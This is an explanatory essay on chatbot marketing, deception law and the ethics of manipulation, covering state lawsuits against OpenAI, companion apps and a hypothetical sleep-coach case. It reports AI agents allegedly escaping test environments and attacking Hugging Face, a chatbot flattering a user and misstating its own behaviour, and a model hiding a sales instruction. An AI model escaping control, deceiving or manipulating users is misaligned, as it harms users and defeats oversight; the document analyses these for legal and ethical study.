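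Oregon's original bill would have required a notice before every response, but the final law dropped this. The Commission warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often. Companies may still show more reminders than most states require. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that applying different intervals to adults and minors is difficult, which could push some operators to use Washington's hourly notice for everyone.

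## Marketing claims and the lawsuits over them

Disclosure laws require companies to add a notice to their chatbots. Consumer protection laws also cover claims that companies choose to make, such as advertising that a chatbot is safe for teenagers. In 2026, at least ten American states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about safety. Florida, which sued first, describes many dangerous conversations with ChatGPT but offers much less evidence that OpenAI's advertising led anyone into them.

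### Florida's case

In its *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses five OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman of promoting ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was neither.

Some of the disputed statements concern safety. OpenAI posted on LinkedIn that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and its website describes safety as "core to our mission". Others concern what the products can do. Advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and social media posts promoted it for managing health care. OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

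Florida also alleges that the advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT can make mistakes or invent information, and that OpenAI fails to warn people that the chatbot may encourage self-harm or violence. The state further accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting its safety testing. According to the complaint, the company moved up the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to get ahead of Google by a day, and evaluated the model for one week instead of several months.

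Florida alleges that people relied on these statements when deciding to use or pay for ChatGPT, and that the advertising led users to believe ChatGPT could diagnose medical conditions. The state also alleges that some young users then harmed themselves or became addicted.

The complaint does little to connect particular statements to users' decisions. Florida writes that OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT for health "has already had deadly consequences", and gives the example of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died in 2025. ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with the anti-anxiety medicine Xanax. But Florida doesn't allege that he had seen any of OpenAI's health posts, and he might have asked the same question if OpenAI had never advertised.

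Some of the evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable is also weaker than Florida suggests. The state cites a finding that about 45% of answers about the news contained errors, but that figure covers several companies' chatbots. It also cites a medical study in which, by its own account, people using AI got the wrong diagnosis as often as people working alone. This is good reason to doubt that ChatGPT helps people diagnose themselves, but it doesn't show that they would have done better without it. Many of the other errors the state cites come from older models, and a court judging a 2026 advertisement would need to know how well the 2026 product worked.

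Florida relies mainly on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The state also sued for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (harm to the community as a whole). Several of these claims could succeed even if a court found nothing wrong with the advertising, because a product can be dangerous no matter how its maker describes it.

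OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press when Florida sued, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*. On September 28 the state asked for a temporary injunction, which would restrain the company before a trial. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists both the lawsuit and the request as under deliberation.

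### Eight more states, and OpenAI's reply

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others, all while pretending to be agreeable and compassionate. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

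The states rely mainly on consumer protection laws. Nebraska invokes its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT was safe, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) explains that Iowa also focuses on missing warnings and restrictions. This claim depends less on what OpenAI chose to promote, because a parent who never saw an advertisement could still have gone without a warning.

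OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It told Levy that the service is for people aged 13 and over, and that those under 18 need a parent or guardian's permission. The version for teenagers has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexually explicit content. ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, and outside experts review the company's policies and the model's behaviour.

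The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

These points are relevant to whether ChatGPT is safe for a typical teenager, but less relevant to the young people in the lawsuits. An average of 15 minutes can include a few people who talk to it for hours, and a student who uses it for homework may also confide in it at night. OpenAI's account of its safeguards is a more direct answer to the charge of deception. A company can promise to help keep teenagers safe without guaranteeing that none will be harmed.

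The dispute then depends on whether the safeguards work as parents would expect. Florida's Attorney General's Office alleges that the free version has no age check, and that OpenAI alerts parents only if they have linked their account to their child's, and then only in "limited situations". OpenAI's statement that minors need permission could accurately describe its rules even if nothing stops a 12-year-old from ignoring them. But a parent might reasonably assume that there is some way of asking for that permission.

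### California and the safety of testing

The October lawsuits also covered risks outside conversations with ChatGPT, including the one named in the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). California's own lawsuit, filed on November 16, centres on such risks, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

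The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it closely monitored experimental models and kept them in secure environments. In July 2026, AI agents running on such models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the agents' escape, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

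California invokes its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The assurances are easier to check than a slogan, because investigators can compare a promise of constant monitoring with the monitoring records. But the most direct victims were harmed whether or not they believed the promise. Hugging Face would have been attacked whatever it had read about OpenAI's safeguards. The assurances could still have affected customers who wanted to buy from a careful company, or made the public and regulators less likely to ask questions.

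### What a state has to show

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency in the United States, set out its test for deception in 1983. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices about a product.

The shop that sold headphones would probably fail this test. It advertised an "impartial guide", which is a claim about how the assistant chooses products. Customers could reasonably believe that claim, and many would shop differently if they knew Orvo had paid for its place at the top.

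State laws vary, but Florida's test is similar. The Florida Attorney General's Office cites a state Supreme Court decision that defines deception as conduct "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. Under such a test, a state generally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or find a customer who believed the advertisement. This helps Florida with the gap between the health posts and Sam Nelson's death. Florida's separate claim of fraudulent misrepresentation is harder to prove, because fraud normally requires that the company knew its statement was false and that people relied on it.

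Under this test, the FTC presumes that claims about health and safety are material. When a company aims ads at a particular group, such as children, the FTC also asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the ads. Florida alleges that OpenAI directed its safety messages at families, so a court may have to decide what a parent would take "safe by default" to mean.

Most experiments on persuasion can't show whether a claim is material, because participants don't choose whether to use the chatbot. In a more useful experiment, researchers would give some parents OpenAI's post about teenagers and others a post on another subject, then ask both groups what they think ChatGPT does to protect children and whether they would let their own children use it.

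### When praise becomes a factual claim

Companies often defend themselves by arguing that a statement was *puffery*, praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would take it as fact. A café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world is puffery, but a claim that its coffee contains no caffeine is factual, because a laboratory can test it. The table applies this distinction to the main statements in Florida's case. The last column lists defences that OpenAI could raise, not ones it has put forward.

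| Statement | What a court could check | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Which protections teenagers get automatically, and how often they fail | "Helps" does not promise that no harm will occur |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Indirect evidence, such as shortened tests | It expresses an aspiration |
| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" | The results of the tests OpenAI used | It covers only certain data science tasks and may be true |
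| A "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Performance on expert-level questions | It is an obvious exaggeration |

The word "safe" is vague by itself but becomes more definite when a company says which users it protects and how, as the post about teenagers does. "By default" suggests that parents don't have to do anything. If the content filters switch on automatically for teenagers but alerts to parents don't, OpenAI could defend the phrase as accurate and Florida could attack it as a half-truth.

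The statement about safety and OpenAI's mission is much harder to challenge because a company can sincerely care about safety and still make bad decisions. Florida cites the allegedly rushed launch of GPT-4o and complaints from former employees as evidence of insincerity. That evidence would be stronger against a specific promise to complete certain tests before a release.

"Ph.D. level" falls in between. Many people would expect answers as good as an expert's, though nobody expects an actual team of people in their pocket. The claim could also be true for physics problems and false for a medical emergency. Florida mentions two people who described nearly the same symptoms of a brain bleed to a chatbot. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. People choosing a tool for health advice need to know about such inconsistency, which a high average score can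 hide.

A company that advertises a "caring" chatbot might mean that the model has feelings, that its designers had users' interests in mind, or only that its replies sound kind. No one can currently verify that a model has feelings, but this doesn't necessarily protect the company, because the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. A court could therefore find a claim about real feelings unsupported without deciding whether a machine can feel. The company would have a better chance of defending "caring" as a description of tone.

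The claim that a chatbot cares about its users is probably material, at least when people use it for emotional support. In the MIT experiment, people who read that a chatbot cared about them trusted it more. Calling a chatbot a "friend" could also be material if it leads people to expect loyalty or confidentiality. The word may be harmless puffery when it appears once in a slogan, but a lonely person who reads it beside a promise of lasting companionship has more reason to take it literally.

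### When the chatbot describes itself

Florida also treats ChatGPT's own words as representations by OpenAI. It alleges that the chatbot falsely presents itself as having human characteristics by using "I", emotional language and claims of friendship. The state argues that this encourages users to share personal information, because they may forget they are talking to a machine or believe the machine is aware.

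This is a weak objection to the word "I" in general. Nearly everyone in the British campaign experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and a reasonable adult can understand "I can help with that" without concluding that the speaker is a person. Florida argues more convincingly that someone may know they are talking to an AI and still misunderstand what it is. A label identifying it as an AI wouldn't correct a user's belief that it loves them.

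Some of the self-descriptions in the complaint are much more specific than "I". Joshua Enneking died by suicide in 2025. According to Florida, ChatGPT had told him that it would alert the authorities if he gave specific plans for an imminent suicide, but then did not alert them. ChatGPT's statement described what the service does, so OpenAI's records could show whether it was true. A user or relative might also have relied on that statement instead of calling for help.

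ChatGPT also seems to have influenced a purchase more directly than any advertisement in the complaint. Allan Brooks, who had not completed high school, came to believe during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had made a great mathematical discovery. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it said it wasn't. It also told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. If OpenAI is as responsible for ChatGPT's statements as it is for its advertisements, this is a clear example of a false statement affecting a customer's choice. OpenAI could reply that a model's unpredictable error differs from a sentence its marketing staff approved.

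These statements came from inside the conversation, so they are not descriptions in the sense used for the experiments. Every customer may see the same advertisement, which lets researchers test it on a thousand people. But ChatGPT may make a particular promise to only one person, so a state that wants to prove a general practice has to show how often ChatGPT makes similar promises.

### Whether small print corrects the impression

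OpenAI could point out that chatbots commonly carry a line of text warning that they can make mistakes. But the FTC looks at the impression the whole advertisement leaves, so a true statement in small print doesn't automatically correct a misleading headline. A correction has to be clear enough for ordinary people to notice and understand. A warning that appears only after someone has subscribed comes too late to inform their decision to subscribe.

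Experiments with mild warnings by Jones and colleagues and by DiGiuseppe and Robison also give little reason to expect that small print makes people careful, though neither study tested whether small print corrects the impression an advertisement gives.

A specific correction would be more likely to work. A health advertisement could state that ChatGPT sometimes fails to recognise emergencies and that people with a sudden, severe headache should call a doctor. This would be material because it might put some people off.

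Executives' public remarks are an even less reliable correction. Opsahl reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman as telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. Someone who had read this could hardly think that OpenAI considered ChatGPT free of risk. But a parent who saw only the post about teenagers would not know about the remark, and even a parent who read it would not learn which bad things might happen to their child.

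### Companion apps

A companion app's description is a large part of what the customer buys. Luka has advertised its app Replika as "the AI companion who cares". Someone who pays for that care may get nothing of value if they stop believing in it, whereas a shopper who buys a book from a biased chatbot still gets the book.

In January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika's marketing. They alleged that Luka, Replika's maker, aimed deceptive advertising at vulnerable people, encouraged them to become emotionally dependent, misrepresented research and made health claims without enough evidence. The health claims are easier to challenge as deceptive because researchers can run a trial to test whether an app reduces loneliness. Luka could defend describing Replika as a companion "who cares" as puffery.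 The complaint doesn't establish that Luka broke the law.

Italy's case against Replika, which is sometimes mentioned alongside this one, was about data protection. In 2025 the country's privacy regulator fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million for processing users' personal data without a proper legal basis, giving them inadequate information about it and lacking an effective way to check their age. The regulator did not rule that calling a chatbot caring was deceptive, so the fine doesn't settle whether the advertising was misleading. The case is still relevant to that description, since people who believe that a companion cares may tell it more about themselves.

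Character.AI users create characters for others to talk to, and some of these characters have presented themselves as therapists, although the company has displayed a notice in its chats that the character is not a real person and that users should treat what it writes as fiction. In 2025 the company said that characters with words such as "therapist" or "doctor" in their names carried an extra warning not to rely on them for professional advice. That August, the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

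A character that insists during the conversation that it is a licensed therapist undermines the notice above it that contradicts this claim. Many users surely understand that they are reading fiction, but the character may be more convincing than the notice because it answers their question in a reassuring voice. Someone in distress also has a strong reason to want the claim to be true. Preventing the character from claiming a licence at all, as the laws in Tennessee and Oregon are meant to do, would be safer than letting it make the claim and asking users not to believe it.

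### Company statements about a model's character

Companies also describe their models' personalities and values in documents that don't look like advertising. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long account of the character it wants its Claude models to have. The company wrote that Claude may have functional emotions, meaning internal states that affect its behaviour somewhat as emotions affect a person's. Anthropic also wrote that it was uncertain whether Claude had any moral status. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes values, such as honesty, that the company wants its models to have.

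Under the test for deception, it matters whether a company describes its aims or its achievements. A company can truthfully say "We want our model to be honest" even if the model sometimes lies, but tests could show that "Our model is honest" is misleading. Readers may easily miss the difference, particularly when a news story shortens the first sentence to the second.

A hedged statement that a model might have feelings is hard to call deceptive if it reflects what the company believes. It could still lead some users to trust the model more because they think it can sympathise with them, and make others feel guilty about ending a conversation. A flat denial could be misleading if the company privately considers the question open.

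Together, experiments by Banks and Li and by Chen and colleagues, which used descriptions written by researchers, suggest that a statement about an AI model's possible feelings may affect users' attachment to it more than their reliance on it for facts. But people might respond differently to a company that seems to be admitting its uncertainty than to one that seems to be marketing its model as a friend.

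Researchers could test this by giving people the same model with a company's actual statement about the model's possible feelings, a plain statement that it is a program, or no statement. They would need to measure how much people trust the answers, what they confide, and whether they come back. They could also vary whether people read the company's full, hedged wording or a one-line summary, since most users will probably see only the summary.

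## Who is responsible for influence that depends on a description

Suppose a developer called Halden advertises its language model as "the AI that cares about you". Nightwell, which makes a sleep app, rents the model and offers it to customers as a sleep coach. In the system prompt, Nightwell tells the coach to sell a £180 yearly plan and never to mention this instruction. A newspaper repeats Halden's slogan in a headline without asking what it means. Denise, who has slept badly since her husband died, reads the headline, talks to the coach every night for a week and buys the plan.

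Halden didn't tell the model to sell anything, and Nightwell didn't claim that it cares. Denise may have bought the plan only because she encountered both the slogan and the sales pitch. However a court would judge the advertising, there is also a moral question about who should be held responsible for her decision.

### Causing, foreseeing and controlling the influence

People can be responsible for an influence because they helped cause it, because they could have foreseen it, or because they controlled what the user knew about it.

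| | Did they help cause the sale? | Could they foresee it? | What could they tell Denise, or find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden (developer) | Yes, if the slogan made her trust the coach | It could expect people to trust a "caring" model more, and some deployers to sell with it | It wrote the slogan and sets the terms for renting the model |
| Nightwell (deployer) | Yes, by writing the sales instruction | Yes, it wanted the sale | It wrote the prompt and every notice in the app |
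| The newspaper | Perhaps, by spreading the slogan | It could expect readers to believe the headline, but not this sale | It wrote the headline |
| Denise (user) | Yes, she chose to buy | She could guess that an app might sell something | She could ask the coach, which had instructions not to tell her |

Nightwell has the weakest excuse. It wanted the sale, caused it, and could have ended the secrecy with one sentence in the app.

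Halden's responsibility depends more on what it could foresee. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent to manipulate could include foreseeable harm, as in the law of negligence, where people are liable for harm they should have expected. On that reading, Halden isn't excused just because Nightwell wrote the prompt. The MIT experiment showed in 2023 that people trust a chatbot more after reading that it cares, and a company that rents out a model knows that some customers will use it to sell things. Halden would have a better defence if it had banned hidden sales instructions and checked for them, and Nightwell had evaded the checks.

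Denise made the final choice, but she had little chance of discovering the instruction. In the bookshop experiment, only about one in seven people noticed any bias in a chatbot instructed to hide its steering. It would be different if Nightwell had told her about the instruction and she had bought the plan anyway.

The newspaper is responsible for presenting a slogan as a fact, though it had no way of knowing about Nightwell's prompt. Third parties can also do harm by making a model less influential. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning of political bias can reduce the influence of even a chatbot instructed to be truthful. A politician who falsely accuses an accurate model of bias is partly responsible when supporters reject its correct answers.

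### How much of the influence depends on silence

Whoever controls what users know is more responsible for a chatbot's influence if that influence would shrink once users knew the truth. In the British campaign experiment, a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points when people saw no notice and by half as much, 6.3 points, when they had read about its instructions. This does not necessarily mean that a campaign that keeps quiet is to blame for half of its chatbot's influence.

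But people who had read the notice may have dismissed good arguments along with weak ones, so some of the lost influence may have been legitimate. Some of the remaining influence may still have been illegitimate.

The shares of an effect attributed to different causes can also add up to more than 100%. Without the instruction to argue for the policy, the chatbot would presumably have moved very few people towards it. By the same arithmetic, the instruction accounts for nearly all of the 12.6 points and the silence for half of them, a total of almost 150%. The same is true of Denise's purchase. If she would not have bought the plan had either the slogan or the sales pitch been missing, then each accounts for the whole purchase, and Nightwell can't halve its blame by pointing to Halden.

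The figure is also an average. Everyone who read the notice may have moved half as far as they otherwise would have, or half of them may not have moved at all. We can't tell from it whether the lack of a notice changed a particular voter's mind.

The result comes from one model and one prompt. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also preferred to test policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Silence seems to matter less in some other settings, such as the bookshop and debunking conspiracy theories.

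Even an exact figure would not measure blame. Nightwell would still be to blame for lying about its coach to a customer who would have bought the plan anyway.

### Whether manipulation requires a concealed purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because somebody has concealed its purpose. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) support this idea. They think covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences, is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. People who don't know about an influence can't consent to it and may fail to resist it. When people do know about it, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if they genuinely accept it and coercion if they don't.

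Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025), which instead defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's thinking or feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Noggle holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. On this theory, hiding a purpose is only one way of causing a mistake.

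Nightwell wronged Denise under both theories, because it hid the coach's purpose and she mistook a sales pitch for concern. The theories differ on cases where a persuader is open about its aim and still succeeds.

In the British experiment, people who had read about the chatbot's aim still moved towards its position on average. If they changed their minds after considering its evidence, that seems like persuasion. But suppose Nightwell displays the notice "This coach has instructions to sell you a plan", and when Denise hesitates, the coach writes that it will be lonely without her. That still looks like manipulation, even though she knows the coach is trying to sell her a plan.

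Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* argues that manipulation can be open. In one of its examples, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a man competing for a promotion tempts his rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again, and makes no secret of why.

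Coercion doesn't describe these cases well. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition in which coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option, but the daughter could still have gone to New York. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) compromises by treating covertness as a useful sign of manipulation, but one that doesn't work for guilt trips and other emotional pressure.

The father's case is easier to judge under Noggle's theory, because he made his daughter feel guiltier than she should have. But he thinks her guilt is appropriate, so we first have to decide how guilty she should feel about the holiday. Political cases are harder still. Under an older version of the theory, paying too much attention to something less important is a fault. A campaign chatbot that talks only about rents might cause that fault in a voter using only true statements, even after an honest notice. But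 people who disagree about housing policy will also disagree about how much attention rents deserve.

Concealment is much easier to check for, because an auditor can look for a hidden instruction without deciding how voters ought to think. That makes it a good target for regulation even if not all manipulation involves concealment.

### An oversold chatbot with no hidden aim

Now suppose Nightwell never wrote the sales instruction and prompted the coach only to answer questions about sleep. Denise trusts the coach because of Halden's slogan. When she mentions that she wakes up gasping for air, the coach suggests a breathing exercise, and she puts off seeing a doctor for months.

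An intent disclosure would reveal nothing here, because nobody has instructed the coach to influence her. Halden uses the slogan to attract customers, but everyone knows advertisements are meant to do that. Yet the slogan has led her to trust medical advice for a bad reason.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is always careless, whether or not it is hidden. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the theory, a manipulator doesn't care whether a method of influence gives people real reasons to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. Halden fits this description, even without hiding anything, if it chose the word "cares" to attract customers and never asked whether the word gave them a reason to trust advice about sleep. The theory's weakness is that much ordinary advertising is careless in the same way, so it would need a threshold to separate Halden's slogan from a picture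 of a smiling family on a cereal box.

A model can also acquire manipulative habits that nobody asked for. Carroll and colleagues point out that models learn from text that contains manipulation, and that developers often train them further on people's approval. If raters tend to prefer a confident tone, a model may learn to sound confident even when it is wrong. A coach trained on customer ratings might learn to flatter customers because they rate flattery highly. Nightwell could then truthfully tell Denise that it had not instructed the coach to persuade her, but the coach's flattery could still do so.

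In that case responsibility shifts towards Halden, which trained the model and can test it for such habits. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe even when those systems behave unpredictably. It would be unreasonable to blame a developer for every strange reply, but flattery is a well-known risk of training on approval.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen doubts that any single fault, including deception, is present in every case of manipulation. If that is right, regulators won't find one feature that identifies all manipulation, but they can still name particular practices, such as hiding a sales instruction or making users feel guilty when they try to leave.

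### When a false belief helps

Suppose, finally, that nobody is selling anything and the coach's advice is sound. Denise sleeps better because she believes the coach cares about her. Her belief has little support. Caring in the ordinary sense requires feelings, and Peters (2026) reports in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious. Should Halden and Nightwell let her go on believing it, or even encourage her?

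The argument from benefit is that she is better off. Peters cites research in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In a study of Replika users, those who thought the chatbot was more conscious and humanlike saw it more positively, and Peters links this to better moods and relationships. People surely feel understood more easily by something they think can understand them.

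But these findings don't show that the false belief caused the benefits. The conversation itself may relieve loneliness, and people who get on well with a chatbot may come to think of it as conscious. The MIT experiment doesn't resolve this, because it didn't measure anyone's health. The belief could also be harmful. Peters mentions users who lost interest in meeting people, or who might come to expect a chatbot's endless patience from their friends. Denise's belief would also make it easier for Nightwell to sell her something if it later decided to.

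According to the argument from informed consent, Denise can't properly agree to a treatment if she has a false idea of what it is. Blease compares this with doctors who give patients a placebo while letting them think it is a real drug. Most medical ethicists strongly oppose this even when the placebo helps, because the deception damages trust and takes a decision away from the patient. The same objection applies to Denise, who might have chosen a bereavement group if she had known that nobody was listening to her at night.

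The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who manipulates a friend into staying away from her abusive partner. Many people would think the benefit to her was large enough to justify this, but also that it would have been better to find an honest way. The case for deceiving Denise is much weaker, because there is no emergency and there may well be an honest way to help her sleep.

### Honest descriptions that still give hope

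Blease suggests avoiding nocebo effects by presenting true facts in an encouraging way, which could also work for support chatbots. Nightwell might write, "This program can't care about you as a friend does. In our trial, six in ten users slept better after a month." This would give Denise a reason for hope that didn't depend on the coach's feelings.

The second sentence has to be true and fair. If five in ten people slept better without the program, saying "six in ten" makes it sound far more useful than it is. Without a trial, Nightwell would have to leave the sentence out.

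The wording of accurate figures can influence people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. Some philosophers conclude that choosing the encouraging version isn't manipulative, because a surgeon has to put it one way or the other. Others disagree, comparing the surgeon to a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door. The surgeon can largely avoid the problem by giving both figures, and so can Nightwell.

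Nobody knows whether an honest description would help Denise as much as the false belief does. Blease describes a study in which people felt better understood by messages from an AI than by messages from humans, but rated the two almost identically when the researchers labelled who had written them. So people seem to get some comfort from an AI's messages even when they know an AI wrote them. But the study was about who wrote the messages, and someone can know that a coach is an AI and still believe that it cares.

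People may not need the false belief. Peters lists ten attitudes, from pretence to delusion, that someone could have when they say "it cares about me". One is to treat the idea as true in imagination, as people do with cartoon characters. If Denise knowingly talks to the coach as though it cared, she can enjoy its company without believing anything false.

### Whether the believer is to blame

Peters asks whether people who really do believe that a chatbot is conscious are at fault for it. The answer uses the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of *epistemic innocence*. A belief that someone holds irrationally, for example by clinging to it against the evidence, can still be innocent in this sense if it meets two conditions:

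- It brings the person a significant epistemic benefit, meaning that it helps them to learn, remember, understand or reason.
- No less irrational belief is available to them that would bring the same benefit.

A better belief can be unavailable to a person because they can't form it at all, because it makes no sense to them, or because giving up the old one would hurt too much.

Peters applies the test to four kinds of user. People who know very little about AI may pass, because the belief explains the chatbot's behaviour and gives them the confidence to explore it, while "it's only a machine" may seem absurd to them. Vulnerable people, such as the bereaved, may also pass, because repeatedly telling their story to someone who seems to understand could help them hold on to their memories and sense of who they are. People who believe it for entertainment fail, because they could easily accept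 the truth and would just find it less fun. Technically trained people who ignore what they know also fail. Peters considers both groups that fail blameworthy.

Denise probably belongs with the vulnerable users. Her belief might be innocent if talking to the coach helped her think about her husband's death and if losing the belief would be too painful. Better sleep alone wouldn't qualify because it isn't an epistemic benefit, although a rested person may well think more clearly. If such indirect benefits count, many comforting beliefs could meet the first condition, and Peters's argument then depends mostly on the second. Peters makes a conceptual argument and doesn't estimate how many users belong to each group. Peters also accepts that a delusion's harms may vastly outweigh its benefits.

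Peters argues that the more humanlike developers make a chatbot, the harder it becomes for users to reach the truth, and the more responsible the developers are for what users believe. The facts that excuse Denise therefore make Halden more responsible. Peters particularly criticizes Replika's maker for advertising a chatbot that "cares" while stating on a separate help page that "Replika is not a sentient being". The company could evidently describe the chatbot accurately, but did so where fewer customers would read it.

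Correcting a belief also gets harder with time. If Denise had learned on the first evening that the coach has no known feelings, she would have lost very little, and Halden and Nightwell could have told her then. After a year of nightly conversations, the same news could feel like another bereavement, and a friend or doctor might reasonably hesitate to press the point.
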